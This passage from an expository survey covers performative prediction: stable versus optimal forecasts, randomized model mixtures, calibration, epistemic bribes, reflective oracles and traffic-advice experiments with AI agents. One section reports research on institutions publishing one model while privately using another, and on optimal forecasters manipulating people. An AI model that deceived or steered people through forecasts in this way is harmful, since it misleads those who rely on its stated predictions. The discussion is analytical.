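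If companies influence each other weakly enough, they don't need a mixture of models. Adhyyan Narang and colleagues showed that ordinary retraining converges if the sum of the squares of the companies' values of ρ is below 1. With ten equally influential companies, each would need a ρ below about 0.32. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) replace this with a condition that accounts for which companies affect which. They put the strengths of influence in a matrix and calculate its spectral radius, the factor by which each round of retraining eventually multiplies a disturbance in the worst case. If the spectral radius is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable set of models.

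For example, suppose ten companies form a ring in which each affects only the next, and a change in one company's model moves the next company's best model by 0.9 times as much. The older condition fails because ten times 0.9 squared is 8.1. But a change shrinks by 10% each time it passes to the next company, so the spectral radius is 0.9 and retraining converges.

When the radius is slightly above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which every learner with only local information accumulates excess loss in proportion to time, at least for a while. This is compatible with Farina and Perdomo's result. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare each model with the best model for that round's data, while regret is measured by comparing the whole history with one fixed model, a much easier standard.

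People may also react to earlier models. A music platform's past playlists, for example, shape what its listeners like today. Farina and Perdomo's proof still works if each round's data depend in any way on all the models so far, but it then shows only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data from the actual sequence of deployments. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that the platform later draws at random from that sequence, because listeners may react to it differently than they did the first time.

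### Forecasts that pass many tests

Perdomo had reached a stable random predictor in 2025 by way of calibration. Suppose a school system knows some facts x about a student, draws a forecast p, and later observes the outcome y, which may depend on both. A test is a function c(x, p). The predictor is performatively multicalibrated to within τ if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

is between −τ and τ for every test on a chosen list. If c is always 1, this only requires the average forecast to match the average outcome. If c is 1 for students at rural schools and 0 for everyone else, it requires the errors for rural students to cancel out. Other tests can give more weight to high forecasts, or to high forecasts for particular students.

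Perdomo starts with an algorithm for defensive forecasting, which keeps the running total of errors small on every test, whatever the outcomes. The school system runs it on n students and keeps the n prediction rules it produces. For each new student, it picks one of them at random. The same martingale argument shows that this random predictor passes the tests. With 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast and take values between −1 and 1, a million observed outcomes are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the average error on every test is at most about 0.021.

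Passing the right tests implies stability. Let h(x) be any alternative forecast. For squared error, ordinary algebra gives

½(y − h)² − ½(y − p)² = ½(p − h)² + (y − p)(p − h).

The left side is the extra loss from using h instead of p. The first term on the right is never negative. In the second, p − h equals (p − ½) − (h − ½). If the list of tests includes p − ½ and h − ½, each part contributes between −τ and τ on average, so the alternative's average loss can be at most 2τ lower than the predictor's. Perdomo proves this for binary outcomes and any chosen collection of alternatives.

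This route assumes that forecasts change only the outcomes. It doesn't cover a loan applicant who closes a credit card to improve a score, because that changes x. The later theorem allows forecasts to change both x and the outcomes, and it also covers other losses. But multicalibration, unlike stability, can show that the errors cancel out within particular groups as well as overall.

### Fewer deployments

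A no-regret algorithm may have to deploy a great many models to find a mixture with a small gap. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their September 2026 paper reduces the number of deployments to about d log(1/τ) for d parameters and a tolerance of τ, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

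When there is only one number to find, the method repeatedly halves a range. On the threshold event, it first deploys 0.5. The river floods, so a higher forecast would have fitted the data better, and the method discards everything below 0.5. It then deploys 0.75. The river doesn't flood, so it discards everything above 0.75. The next forecasts are 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and none is followed by a flood. The seventh forecast is about 0.508, and an equal mix of it and 0.5 has a gap of about 0.004. Retraining on all the data takes about 770 deployments to get a gap that small.

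With more parameters, the method uses a batch of data to estimate the slope of the loss at the deployed model, then cuts from the search region the side where the loss rises. There may be no single solution to close in on, so the method stops when the remaining region is so small that, judging by the slopes, every alternative hardly improves on at least one of the deployed models. By the minimax theorem, there are then odds for choosing among the deployed models such that no alternative does much better on average. The company can calculate these odds without deploying anything else.

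Farina and Perdomo also show that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. They construct problems in which each deployment gives exactly as much information as measuring the value and slope of a hidden convex function at one point. The average of the models in any stable mixture lies near the function's minimum, so known lower bounds on the number of measurements needed to find the minimum also apply to deployments. In the worst case, the number of deployments needed is at least a constant times the smaller of 1/τ² and d log(1/τ), if τ is below a constant divided by d.

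For a tolerance of 0.001 and a model with five parameters, d ln(1/τ) is about 35. At three launches a month, a platform could complete that many in a year. With 1,000 parameters it is about 6,900, which would take nearly two centuries at the same rate. These figures leave out constants, but they suggest that the method is practical only for small models or parts of large ones. When a rough answer will do, gradient descent may need fewer launches for a large model because its guarantee doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

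### Averaging the models

The average of a stable mixture's parameters is not always a stable model, even when people react weakly, so a company that prefers a single model can't always replace the mixture with its average. In an example by Farina and Perdomo, deploying a number θ between 0 and 1 produces the outcome 2θ/3, and the loss is half the squared error. Retraining multiplies the model by 2/3 each time, so it converges to 0, the only stable model. A mixture of 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4 produces outcomes of 0 and 2/3, with an average of 0.5, so 0.5 is the best constant. Its loss is 1/24, the same as the mixture's, so the mixture is perfectly stable. But the mixture's average model is 0.75, which produces an outcome of 0.5 and is not stable.

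The September paper therefore uses a stricter condition. Let S(θ) be the slope of the loss at θ on the data that θ itself brings about. The condition requires the average of S(θ)·(θ − θ′) to be at most τ for every alternative θ′. When the loss is convex, this implies that the mixture is stable to within τ. In the example, the slope is θ/3, so for θ′ = 0 the condition limits the average of θ²/3. That average is zero only if the mixture always chooses 0, so the stricter condition rules out the misleading mixture.

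If a mixture meets the stricter condition and ρ, the measure of how strongly retraining responds to a change in the model, is at most 1, the average model is stable to within the same τ. The average model's gap is at most

τ + ½(εβ − γ) × (a measure of how spread out the models are),

where ε, β and γ are the sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity in ρ = εβ/γ. When ρ is at most 1, the second term is zero or negative. This covers the borderline case of ρ = 1, for which no method was previously known to find a stable model from a limited amount of data.

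With the threshold event, averaging the two predictions removes the benefit of randomizing between them. If the forecaster announces 0.505, the average of 0.50 and 0.51, every year, the river never floods. Even when people respond smoothly, the average of a mixture need not be stable if ρ is above 1.

### Penalties instead of mixtures

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how retraining can settle on one model even when the model's influence on outcomes is very strong. The main assumption is that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For instance, a video's watch time might equal its quality q plus three times its predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Plain retraining replaces each prediction p with q + 3p, so the predictions grow without limit.

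Suppose the company adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. The next prediction is then (q + 3p)/(1 + δ). With δ = 5, this is q/6 + p/2, and the predictions converge to q/3. They rank the videos correctly by quality, but they are inaccurate, because actual watch time is then q + 3 × q/3 = 2q, six times the prediction. In this simple model, the company could also work out the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining and correct for it.

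A penalty can fail in the threshold event. With δ = 1, the best penalized forecast after a flood is 0.5, and announcing 0.5 causes another flood, so the forecaster announces 0.5 and the river floods every year. Hardt's results apply to more regular responses, in which the best new prediction is a fixed part plus a multiple of the old one, or a suitable generalization of this. Where that holds, a penalty is simpler than a mixture and avoids treating people at random.

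### What it costs to deploy a random model

The student in the earlier example has a 78% chance of graduating without help and an 83% chance with it, and the school system helps students whose announced chance is below 80%. The system could announce 79.9% with probability 0.4 and 80% with probability 0.6. Four in ten such students would then get help, so on average 80% of all such students would graduate.

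Mixing gains very little here. A definite forecast of 80% has a gap of only 0.0004 in squared error, and the mixture reduces it to about 0.00002. The individual forecasts are less accurate, since 79.9% is wrong by 3.1 points and 80% by two, while a definite 80% is always wrong by two. Mixing also means that students with identical records receive different treatment. The case for mixing is much stronger when the intervention is as powerful as the sandbags.

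The unequal treatment depends partly on how the institution makes the draw. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study how to turn a random yes-or-no classifier into a definite one. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of a yes and another has a 51% chance. An earlier method, which gives each person a separate pseudo-random threshold, closely reproduces the overall share of yeses, but these two people get different answers about half the time. If everyone shares a single random threshold, their answers differ only 1% of the time, but the total number of yeses varies more. For example, if everyone has about a 50% chance, nearly everyone gets the same answer.

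A school system faces a similar choice. If it draws one model a year for the whole state, students with the same record are treated alike within that year but may not be from one year to the next. If it draws a model for each student, the number who get help is steadier, but classmates with the same record may be treated differently. The two methods also have different effects when people affect each other. Sending half of all drivers to each road every day produces different traffic from sending all of them to one road on half the days. Farina and Perdomo's basic theorem covers the case where the whole population faces the one model drawn.

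Fairness researchers disagree about whether such lotteries are objectionable. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists objections to equalizing two groups' error rates by randomizing decisions for some members of the better-served group: the people affected are simply unlucky, and the other group gains nothing. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) supports randomization with an example in which every deterministic classifier that favors two groups at equal rates is wrong half the time, while a randomized classifier meets the same requirement with an error rate of 3/8.

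*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries more directly. Following the philosopher John Broome, it argues that when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving them a chance. This argument would justify the school system's lottery if the system had only enough tutors for four students in ten. The argument is weak if there are enough tutors for everyone, because the system would then be withholding help only to make the forecasts match the outcomes.

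Random labels may also change how the staff respond. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may ignore predictions designed around social preferences they don't share. Teachers who learn that two identical students were given different labels at random might likewise stop using the labels. The mixture would then no longer be stable, because the school system calculated the odds from data on teachers who trusted the labels.

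## The view that a self-consistent prediction is the wrong goal

When a mixture of models has a small gap, as Farina and Perdomo's mixtures do, no alternative would do much better on the data the mixture brings about. But another model might have brought about data that were much easier to predict, or outcomes that people would have preferred. Critics of self-consistency think these differences in what models bring about matter more, so they consider consistency the wrong reason to randomize.

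### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let L(θ, θ′) again be the average loss of θ′ on the data that θ brings about. The performative risk of θ is L(θ, θ). A model θ is performatively stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) for every alternative θ′, and performatively optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. Only in the definition of optimality is each alternative evaluated on the data that it would itself bring about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, neither property implies the other.

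For the threshold event with squared error, the performative risk of a forecast p is (1 − p)² when p is at most one half and p² when it is higher. The lowest risk is 0.25, at p = 0.5, so announcing 50% is optimal. That forecast isn't stable, because the event happens after it is announced, and a forecast of 100% would have had no error on that outcome.

For any forecast of a single probability, the performative risk under squared error has two parts:

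L(p, p) = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)².

The first part measures how uncertain the event remains after the announcement, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. A self-consistent forecast makes the second part zero, regardless of the first. An optimal forecast minimizes the sum, so it may be inaccurate if that makes the event sufficiently easier to predict.

In the election where a confident forecast keeps the leading candidate's supporters at home, the self-consistent forecast is 77.7%, with a risk of 0.173. The optimal forecast is 70.3%. With that forecast, more supporters vote, the true chance of winning rises to 83.4%, and the risk falls to 0.156. A pollster who wants the best expected score will therefore understate the candidate's chances by 13 percentage points.

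A self-consistent forecast usually does not get the best expected score. At a self-consistent forecast p, the slope of the risk is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. Unless p is 50% or the response is flat at p, the pollster can improve the expected score by moving the forecast slightly away from p. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a more general result for smooth scoring rules. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a suitable distribution, the probability is zero that any forecast giving every outcome some chance is both optimal and self-consistent.

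### A stable model with the highest possible loss

Stable and optimal models can be close together when people react weakly, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that they can also be arbitrarily far apart in quality. In their example, the model is a number θ, the outcome is z = εθ, and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

The performative risk is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Suppose β and γ are 1, ε is 0.8, and θ can be anything from −10 to 10. The best model for an outcome z is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, and the only stable model is θ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −10 and 10, where it is −30.

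A company that starts at 10 and retrains will deploy 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. Its risk rises from −30 to −19.2 to −12.3 and continues towards 0, the worst possible value. If the range extends to 100 in each direction, the stable model's risk is 3,000 above the optimum, and a wider range increases the difference.

Here ρ is 0.8, which meets the usual condition for retraining to converge, ρ < 1. Miller and colleagues found that the performative risk is convex if ρ ≤ ½ and people's responses meet a further condition. The company can then find the optimal model by standard methods. When ρ is between ½ and 1, retraining can converge reliably to the worst model available. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated without learning whether those ideas are reasonable.

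The example depends heavily on its loss function, though. With β and γ equal to 1, the loss is the same as

½(θ − z)² − ½z².

The first term is squared error, and the second rewards large outcomes in either direction. The stable model predicts 0 and the outcome is 0, so its prediction is perfectly accurate. It does badly only because the company also wants large outcomes.

### Calibrated, with almost the worst possible score

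The construction that Perdomo published in 2025 avoids this weakness by using squared error alone. The true chance of an event is always one percentage point away from the forecast:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

No definite forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the forecaster announces 50% or 50.1% with equal probability. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%.

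The forecaster also does well on more demanding tests. For a test that weights each error by a function c(p) of the forecast, the average weighted error is

0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.501)).

If c is continuous, this approaches zero as the two forecasts get closer. A test that treats 50% and 50.1% as separate forecasts would still detect errors, but only of one percentage point.

Yet the forecaster has made the event about as unpredictable as a coin toss:

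| Forecast | True chance of the event | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 |
| 49% | 50% | 0.2501 |
| 50% or 50.1%, equally likely | 50.05% on average | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The random forecaster's error is within 0.0001 of the highest that any forecast can produce here. Announcing 0% or 100% would have reduced that error to one twenty-fifth of its size.

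Perdomo describes the random forecasts as explaining none of the variance in outcomes. This is also true of a constant forecast of 0%, whose error of 0.01 is slightly more than the variance of the outcomes it brings about. No forecast in the example could explain why the event happens on some occasions and not others, because nobody has any information that distinguishes one occasion from another. A forecast of 0% scores well because it almost eliminates the variation, so the calibrated forecaster has missed an opportunity to influence the event rather than to explain it.

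Squared error also gives no reason to prefer a forecast of 0% to one of 100%. If the event is a student dropping out of school, one of these forecasts leads to almost no students dropping out and the other to almost all of them dropping out, but both forecasts get the same score.

### Steering on purpose

Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts aren't enough and that a good predictor has to "actively steer" the data. The loss function determines which way it steers. Squared error favors whatever outcomes are easiest to predict. If y is 1 when a student graduates and 0 otherwise, a loss of −y favors predictions that help students graduate. That loss doesn't measure accuracy, but a company or school system can combine accuracy and better outcomes in one loss.

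The threshold event is a strong argument for judging predictions by the outcomes they cause as well as by their accuracy. Announcing 50% every year gives the lowest possible error but causes a flood every year. The equal mix of 50% and 51% is nearly stable but only halves the number of floods. Announcing 51% every year prevents them all and raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.2601. If the loss includes even a small penalty for floods, the forecaster should announce slightly more than 50% every year.

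Steering requires more knowledge than retraining, because the forecaster has to predict how people would react to forecasts nobody has made yet. Miller and colleagues propose doing this in two stages. The company first estimates how the data depend on the model, then chooses the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the company may steer people in the wrong direction. Retraining doesn't require this estimate, which is a practical argument for stability even if optimality is the better goal.

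### The charge of manipulation

The forecaster who protects the town by announcing 51% every year tells it something false. Others conclude from cases like this that optimality is a more dangerous goal than self-consistency. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty, because a forecast that may be far from the true chance is a poor basis for decisions. They note that an optimal model can be manipulative, for example in a recommendation system, and consider performative stability a better goal.

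Their bank run example shows how much harm an optimal forecast can do even when the forecaster cares only about accuracy. Of the three self-consistent forecasts, 10% and 90% both have a squared error of 0.09, and 60% has an error of 0.24. The newspaper has an incentive to print 100% instead, which lowers the error to 0.054 because readers then withdraw their money and the chance of a run becomes 94.6%.

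Lending provides a more ordinary example. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, adapt the coin whose bias depends on the forecast. An applicant has a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and repays a loan with probability ½ + μx + εθx when the bank's model forecasts ½ + θx. The stable and optimal models are

θ = μ/(1 − ε) and θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

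If μ and ε are both 0.2, as they were for the coin, these are 0.25 and ⅓. The stable model correctly gives applicants with x = −1 a 25% chance of repaying. The optimal model gives them a 16.7% chance, which lowers their true chance to 23.3%. The optimal model still predicts better on average because its exaggerated forecasts make the two groups' repayment rates differ more.

The bank can do even better by publishing one model and using another. Suppose it publishes a model with θ = 0.5, which predicts that applicants with x = −1 have no chance of repaying. Their true chance then falls to 20%, and the bank privately uses a model that forecasts 20%. The average squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.183 for the optimal single model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that institutions can generally lower their risk in this way. They also consider institutions that include a penalty for deceiving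 users in their objective, perhaps out of concern for their reputation. They find that this does not protect users enough and argue for regulation.

Defenders of steering can reply that a stable forecast also influences people, and that aiming only for stability leaves the direction of that influence to chance. In the bank run, repeated updating leads to 10% or 90% depending on which figure the newspaper happens to print first. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that the result depends on such accidents, but consider this safer than letting a forecaster choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve some goal. This is a reasonable precaution with a forecaster whose goals nobody can check, such as an advanced AI system. But an editor who knows that both 10% and 90% would be accurate can hardly justify leaving the choice to chance.

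The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a forecaster can insist on consistency and still care about outcomes. The editor can print 10%, which is both honest and best for depositors. In Perdomo's construction, every forecast is within one percentage point of the truth, so the forecaster can choose between 0% and 100% by their consequences and remain almost perfectly honest. These examples are good evidence that consistency is not enough, but they don't show that a forecaster should give it up. The flood is a harder case because every forecast that protects the town is wrong by more than 50 percentage points, so the forecaster has to choose between misleading the town and letting it flood at least some of the time.

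### Beliefs that affect the truth

Philosophers have had a similar debate about what a person should believe. In 2013 Hilary Greaves described several cases in which someone's credences affect the facts they are about. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, analyze three of them:

- In Promotion, Alice's boss dislikes confident people. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.
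- In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, so is his chance of success.
- In Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2.

Suppose each person wants the lowest total squared error. The stable and optimal credences are then:

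| Case | Stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | Any credence | 0% or 100% |
| Imps | 100% for the visible child, 50% for each of the others | 0% for the visible child, 100% for each of the others |

Imps is the most troubling case. If Emily believes what she sees, the ten other children are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and her total error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can convince herself that the visible child isn't there, she is completely wrong about that child but right about the other ten, and her total error is 1. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. If Emily sets her other credences to match the chances, her expected error is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², where x is her credence that the visible child is there. This error rises steadily from x = 0 to x = 1, so the only stable credence, x = 1, is the least accurate one, as in the example by Miller and colleagues.

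Greaves argued that any theory on which accuracy is the only goal of belief implies that Emily should take the bribe, though doing so seems plainly irrational. Two such theories are versions of epistemic decision theory, which applies the theory of rational choice to beliefs. The evidential version scores a credence against the facts one should expect on learning that one holds it, and the causal version scores it against the facts that adopting it would bring about. Like performative optimality, both judge each credence by the facts that go with it, and both imply that Emily should take the bribe.

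The evidential and causal versions would disagree if the children had decided yesterday whether to come out, based on a reliable prediction of what Emily would believe today. Believing that the child she sees isn't there would then be good evidence that the others were coming out, so the evidential version would still recommend it. But Emily could no longer influence the children, so the causal version would recommend believing what she sees, as stability does. Published forecasts, however, affect events causally, so both versions recommend the optimal forecast for them.

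Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves confuses evaluating the act of adopting a belief with evaluating the state of having it. An act is good if it has good effects, while a belief is good if it matches the world. They illustrate the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a man around a shop and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket differs from his shopping list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if it differs from the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the notes, and a false belief doesn't become good by causing other beliefs to be true.

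On this view, Emily should compare credences while holding fixed the chances that result from her present state of mind. Whatever she currently believes, she should prefer to be certain that the child she can see is there. Performative stability uses the same comparison, and here it gives the intuitively right answer. It is less helpful in Promotion. If Alice's credence is 30%, her chance is 70%, so she should prefer a credence of 70%, but at 70% she should prefer 30%. She is satisfied only at 50%, and from any other credence she should prefer one on the other side of 50%. Retraining on the latest result can swing back and forth forever in much the same way.

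Some philosophers defend norms closer to optimality. *Counterfactualism Handout* argues for a norm that critics say licenses epistemic bribes, and relates it to the idea that one may assert whatever would be likely enough to be true if one asserted it. Applying that idea to public forecasts is risky, because it could allow the newspaper to announce a bank run on the grounds that the announcement would make a run 94.6% likely.

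Konek and Levinstein's argument supports stability as a standard for beliefs, but publishing a forecast is an act. The pollster who announces 70.3% can correctly believe that the candidate's chance is 83.4%. An objection to the announcement therefore has to be based on what the pollster owes voters, who will take the published figure as the pollster's honest opinion.

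## Whether people react to the announced forecast or to the odds behind it

When a forecaster randomizes, people can react to the draw or to the odds. So far the town by the river has reacted only to the draw. If it knew the forecaster's method, it could react to the odds instead, and if it needed a week to fill its sandbags, it would have to act before hearing any forecast. The theorems about random forecasts make different assumptions about this, so it helps to separate four situations:

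- People act before the draw, or nothing they do affects the event.
- People know the odds and react to them.
- Everyone hears the same draw and reacts to it.
- Each person receives a separate draw and reacts to that.

### Acting before the draw

Foster and Vohra's calibration theorem covers only reactions to the odds, because it requires the adversary to choose the weather without seeing which forecast was drawn. If the forecaster picks 50% or 51% at random, the chance of a flood is the same after either forecast, so the adversary can't make floods follow only the lower one.

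Foster and Hart point out that the same holds in games like Matching Pennies, where a player who flips a coin to choose heads or tails can safely disclose the coin's odds but not how it landed.

### Reacting to the odds

An adversary who knows the method and the record can work out today's odds, so the theorem also covers a town that reacts to the odds. For example, the town might ignore the draw and put up sandbags if the average of the possible announcements, weighted by their odds, is above 50%.

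Suppose the forecaster uses the hedging method with whole percentages, after trying each forecast once. Every forecast up to 50% was followed by a flood, and every higher one by a dry year. The gap between actual and expected floods is therefore +0.5 at 50% and −0.51 at 51%, and the method randomizes between these two forecasts. Their average is above 50%, so the town puts up sandbags and the river doesn't flood, whichever forecast is announced. If the method announced 50%, the gap at 50% returns to zero, and the next year the method announces 50% with certainty. The average is then exactly 50%, so the town does nothing, the river floods, and the gap at 50% is +0.5 again.

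Over the years, floods follow half of the 50% forecasts. The forecaster announces 51% less and less often, because the gap for that forecast keeps growing and the method gives forecasts with large gaps a low probability. The long-run record is therefore calibrated. Yet anyone who knows the odds can tell each year whether the river will flood, and every forecast is off by about 50 percentage points.

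Reflective oracles avoid this problem because programs don't have access to the odds. The liar program outputs the opposite of every answer it receives, so if the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, which changes smoothly with x.

The same is true of the town that reacts to the draw. If the forecaster announces 50% with probability x and 51% otherwise, the river floods with probability x. The chance of a flood therefore changes smoothly with the odds even though the town reacts abruptly to the draw, which is why suitable odds exist. If the town reacts abruptly to the odds themselves, suitable odds are not guaranteed to exist.

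A reflective oracle could not exist if programs could read the odds behind its answers. Suppose a program could read the chance that the oracle will say the program is more likely than not to output 1. The program outputs 0 if that chance is at least 50%, and 1 otherwise. If the chance is at least 50%, the program certainly outputs 0, so the chance should have been zero. If the chance is less than 50%, the program certainly outputs 1, so the chance should have been 100%.

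Programs can estimate the odds by calling the oracle repeatedly, but this doesn't cause a contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that if a program makes a limited number of calls, its output probability is a polynomial in the oracle's odds, so it changes continuously. For example, suppose a program makes 101 calls about itself and outputs whichever answer came up less often. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 60%, the program outputs 1 about 2% of the time, and at 40% it does so about 98% of the time. The program's probability falls steeply between those points, but it is exactly 50% when the oracle's is 50%, so the oracle can still be consistent.

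### Reacting to a public draw

Farina and Perdomo's theorems on stable mixtures hold even when everyone hears the draw, but they guarantee stability only on average over the draws. With the equal mix of 0.50 and 0.51, a resident who knows how the town reacts can predict every flood and every dry year from the announcement. The forecaster can't publish the resident's predictions instead, because announcing 100% would make the town put up sandbags.

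The mixture also works only if the town keeps taking the forecasts at face value. After a few years, people may notice that 50% always means a flood and start putting up sandbags after either announcement. The river then never floods, a constant forecast of 0 would be perfect, and the mixture's gap rises from 0.005 to 0.255. A forecaster can adjust to this by continuing to learn rather than drawing from the old mixture.

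Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, examined which guarantees hold when forecasts are "leaky", meaning that people see them before they act. Ordinary calibration can't be guaranteed for leaky forecasts, but definite forecasts can guarantee smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts much as continuous calibration does. Anyone who knows the method and the record can calculate a definite forecast in advance, so a guarantee that holds against every adversary also holds against one who has seen the forecast.

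Pooling nearby forecasts makes the calibration test much easier to pass. In an example by Foster and Hart, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Counting the two forecasts separately gives an average calibration error of about 33 percentage points. Pooling them reduces the error to almost zero, because it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%.

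Some random methods also pass the pooled test when their forecasts leak. If a method only randomizes between two very close forecasts, learning which one was drawn barely helps an adversary, because both count towards nearly the same record. So using the more lenient test matters more here than whether the forecaster randomizes.

Definite forecasts have a further, strong advantage when the public hears the forecast and responds smoothly. Suppose the same forecast always produces the same result, and this result changes continuously with the forecast. Forecasts close to a number c then produce results close to the one c produces, so the pooled record can be good only if most forecasts are nearly self-consistent. For example, the pollster facing a strong underdog effect would eventually publish figures close to 50.8% most of the time, without needing to know how voters react.

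### Separate draws and the El Farol bar

Randomization is most useful when people compete for limited space and each receives separate advice. The standard example, from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), was inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home if they expect more.

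Any attendance forecast above or below 60 proves wrong if everyone believes it. If they expect 50 people, all 100 go, and if they expect 70, nobody goes.

Now suppose an adviser privately tells each person to go with probability 0.6, using a separate draw for each. If everyone follows the advice, average attendance is 60. The standard deviation, a measure of how far attendance typically is from the average, is

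√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9.

Between 50 and 70 people come on about 97% of nights. If the adviser instead made a single draw for everyone, average attendance would still be 60, but all 100 would come on 60% of nights and nobody on the others. The standard deviation would be 49, ten times as large as with separate draws.

With separate draws, the adviser can also publish a forecast of 60 and usually be nearly right. Larger crowds make this even more reliable. With 10,000 people and room for 6,000, the standard deviation is about 49, or half a percent of the population.

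The adviser doesn't have to keep the odds secret either. Because the draws are independent, you can't learn anything from your own advice about what the other 99 people will do. If they all follow theirs, going to the bar gives you about a 42% chance of an enjoyable evening, whatever the adviser told you. Private advice about the bar therefore gives no one the advantage of hearing the public flood forecast, which lets a person predict the outcome perfectly.

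This also means that the advice gives people no particular reason to follow it. They will be willing to follow it only if going and staying home seem about equally good. The adviser can fix this by choosing exactly 59 people at random and telling only them to go. Those 59 enjoy their evening, and anyone else who went would be the sixtieth guest and find the bar too crowded. Each person then does best by following the advice as long as everyone else does, which makes this a correlated equilibrium, like drivers obeying a traffic light.

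Arthur's own solution was a computer simulation with no adviser. Each of the 100 people had a small personal set of rules for predicting attendance and acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. If 35 people came last week, one rule might predict 35 again, and another might predict 65, the mirror image around 50. Average attendance always converged to 60. The rules in use kept changing, but on average about 40% predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. Nobody randomized after the initial distribution of rules, so differences between people can spread out their decisions as separate random draws would. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same rules.

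### Traffic guidance

Navigation services face the same problem as the adviser. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) notes that recommending one route to every user can overload the route if too many take it.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested shared messages in a simple traffic game. N drivers repeatedly choose between two identical roads, and a road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If they divide equally, everyone takes 60 minutes, and if they all choose the same road, everyone takes 100. If each driver decides by tossing a separate fair coin, the average travel time is 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 60.8 minutes for 50 drivers and 62 for 20. If a single coin toss sent everyone to the same road, they would each take 100 minutes every day.

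In the main experiment, the drivers were 50 AI agents, all running the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. The agents always knew their own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the daily message that all of them received. They ran each version ten times for 60 rounds:

| Daily message | Median travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
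| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96% of agents used the same road. They avoided the other road because they expected a crowd there, so the warning prevented the switch it predicted. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, but almost none did, even in runs extended to 100 rounds.

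Giving agents different messages worked much better. In groups of 20, some received the tip with the warning and the others received yesterday's travel times. The median travel time was 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when 5 did, 69 when 10 did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of agents chose yesterday's less crowded road without the warning, compared with about 4% with it. If these shares stay the same in a mixed group, warning about 30% of agents brings the average share choosing that road to one half. This calculation explains why warning a minority helped, although the actual groups split less evenly than it predicts.

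The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about three minutes to the average travel time in groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 and about five minutes in groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash. Groups running GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even when given only the tip.

People coped well with a shared message. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people for 12 groups of 20. Six groups received yesterday's travel times, and six received the tip with the warning. Their average travel times were 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, respectively, about what they would have been if each person had chosen a road by coin toss. But some participants consistently took the road that had been less crowded the day before, and others consistently avoided it. These differences probably helped to keep the roads balanced, as they did in Arthur's simulations, although the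 experiment did not isolate their effect.

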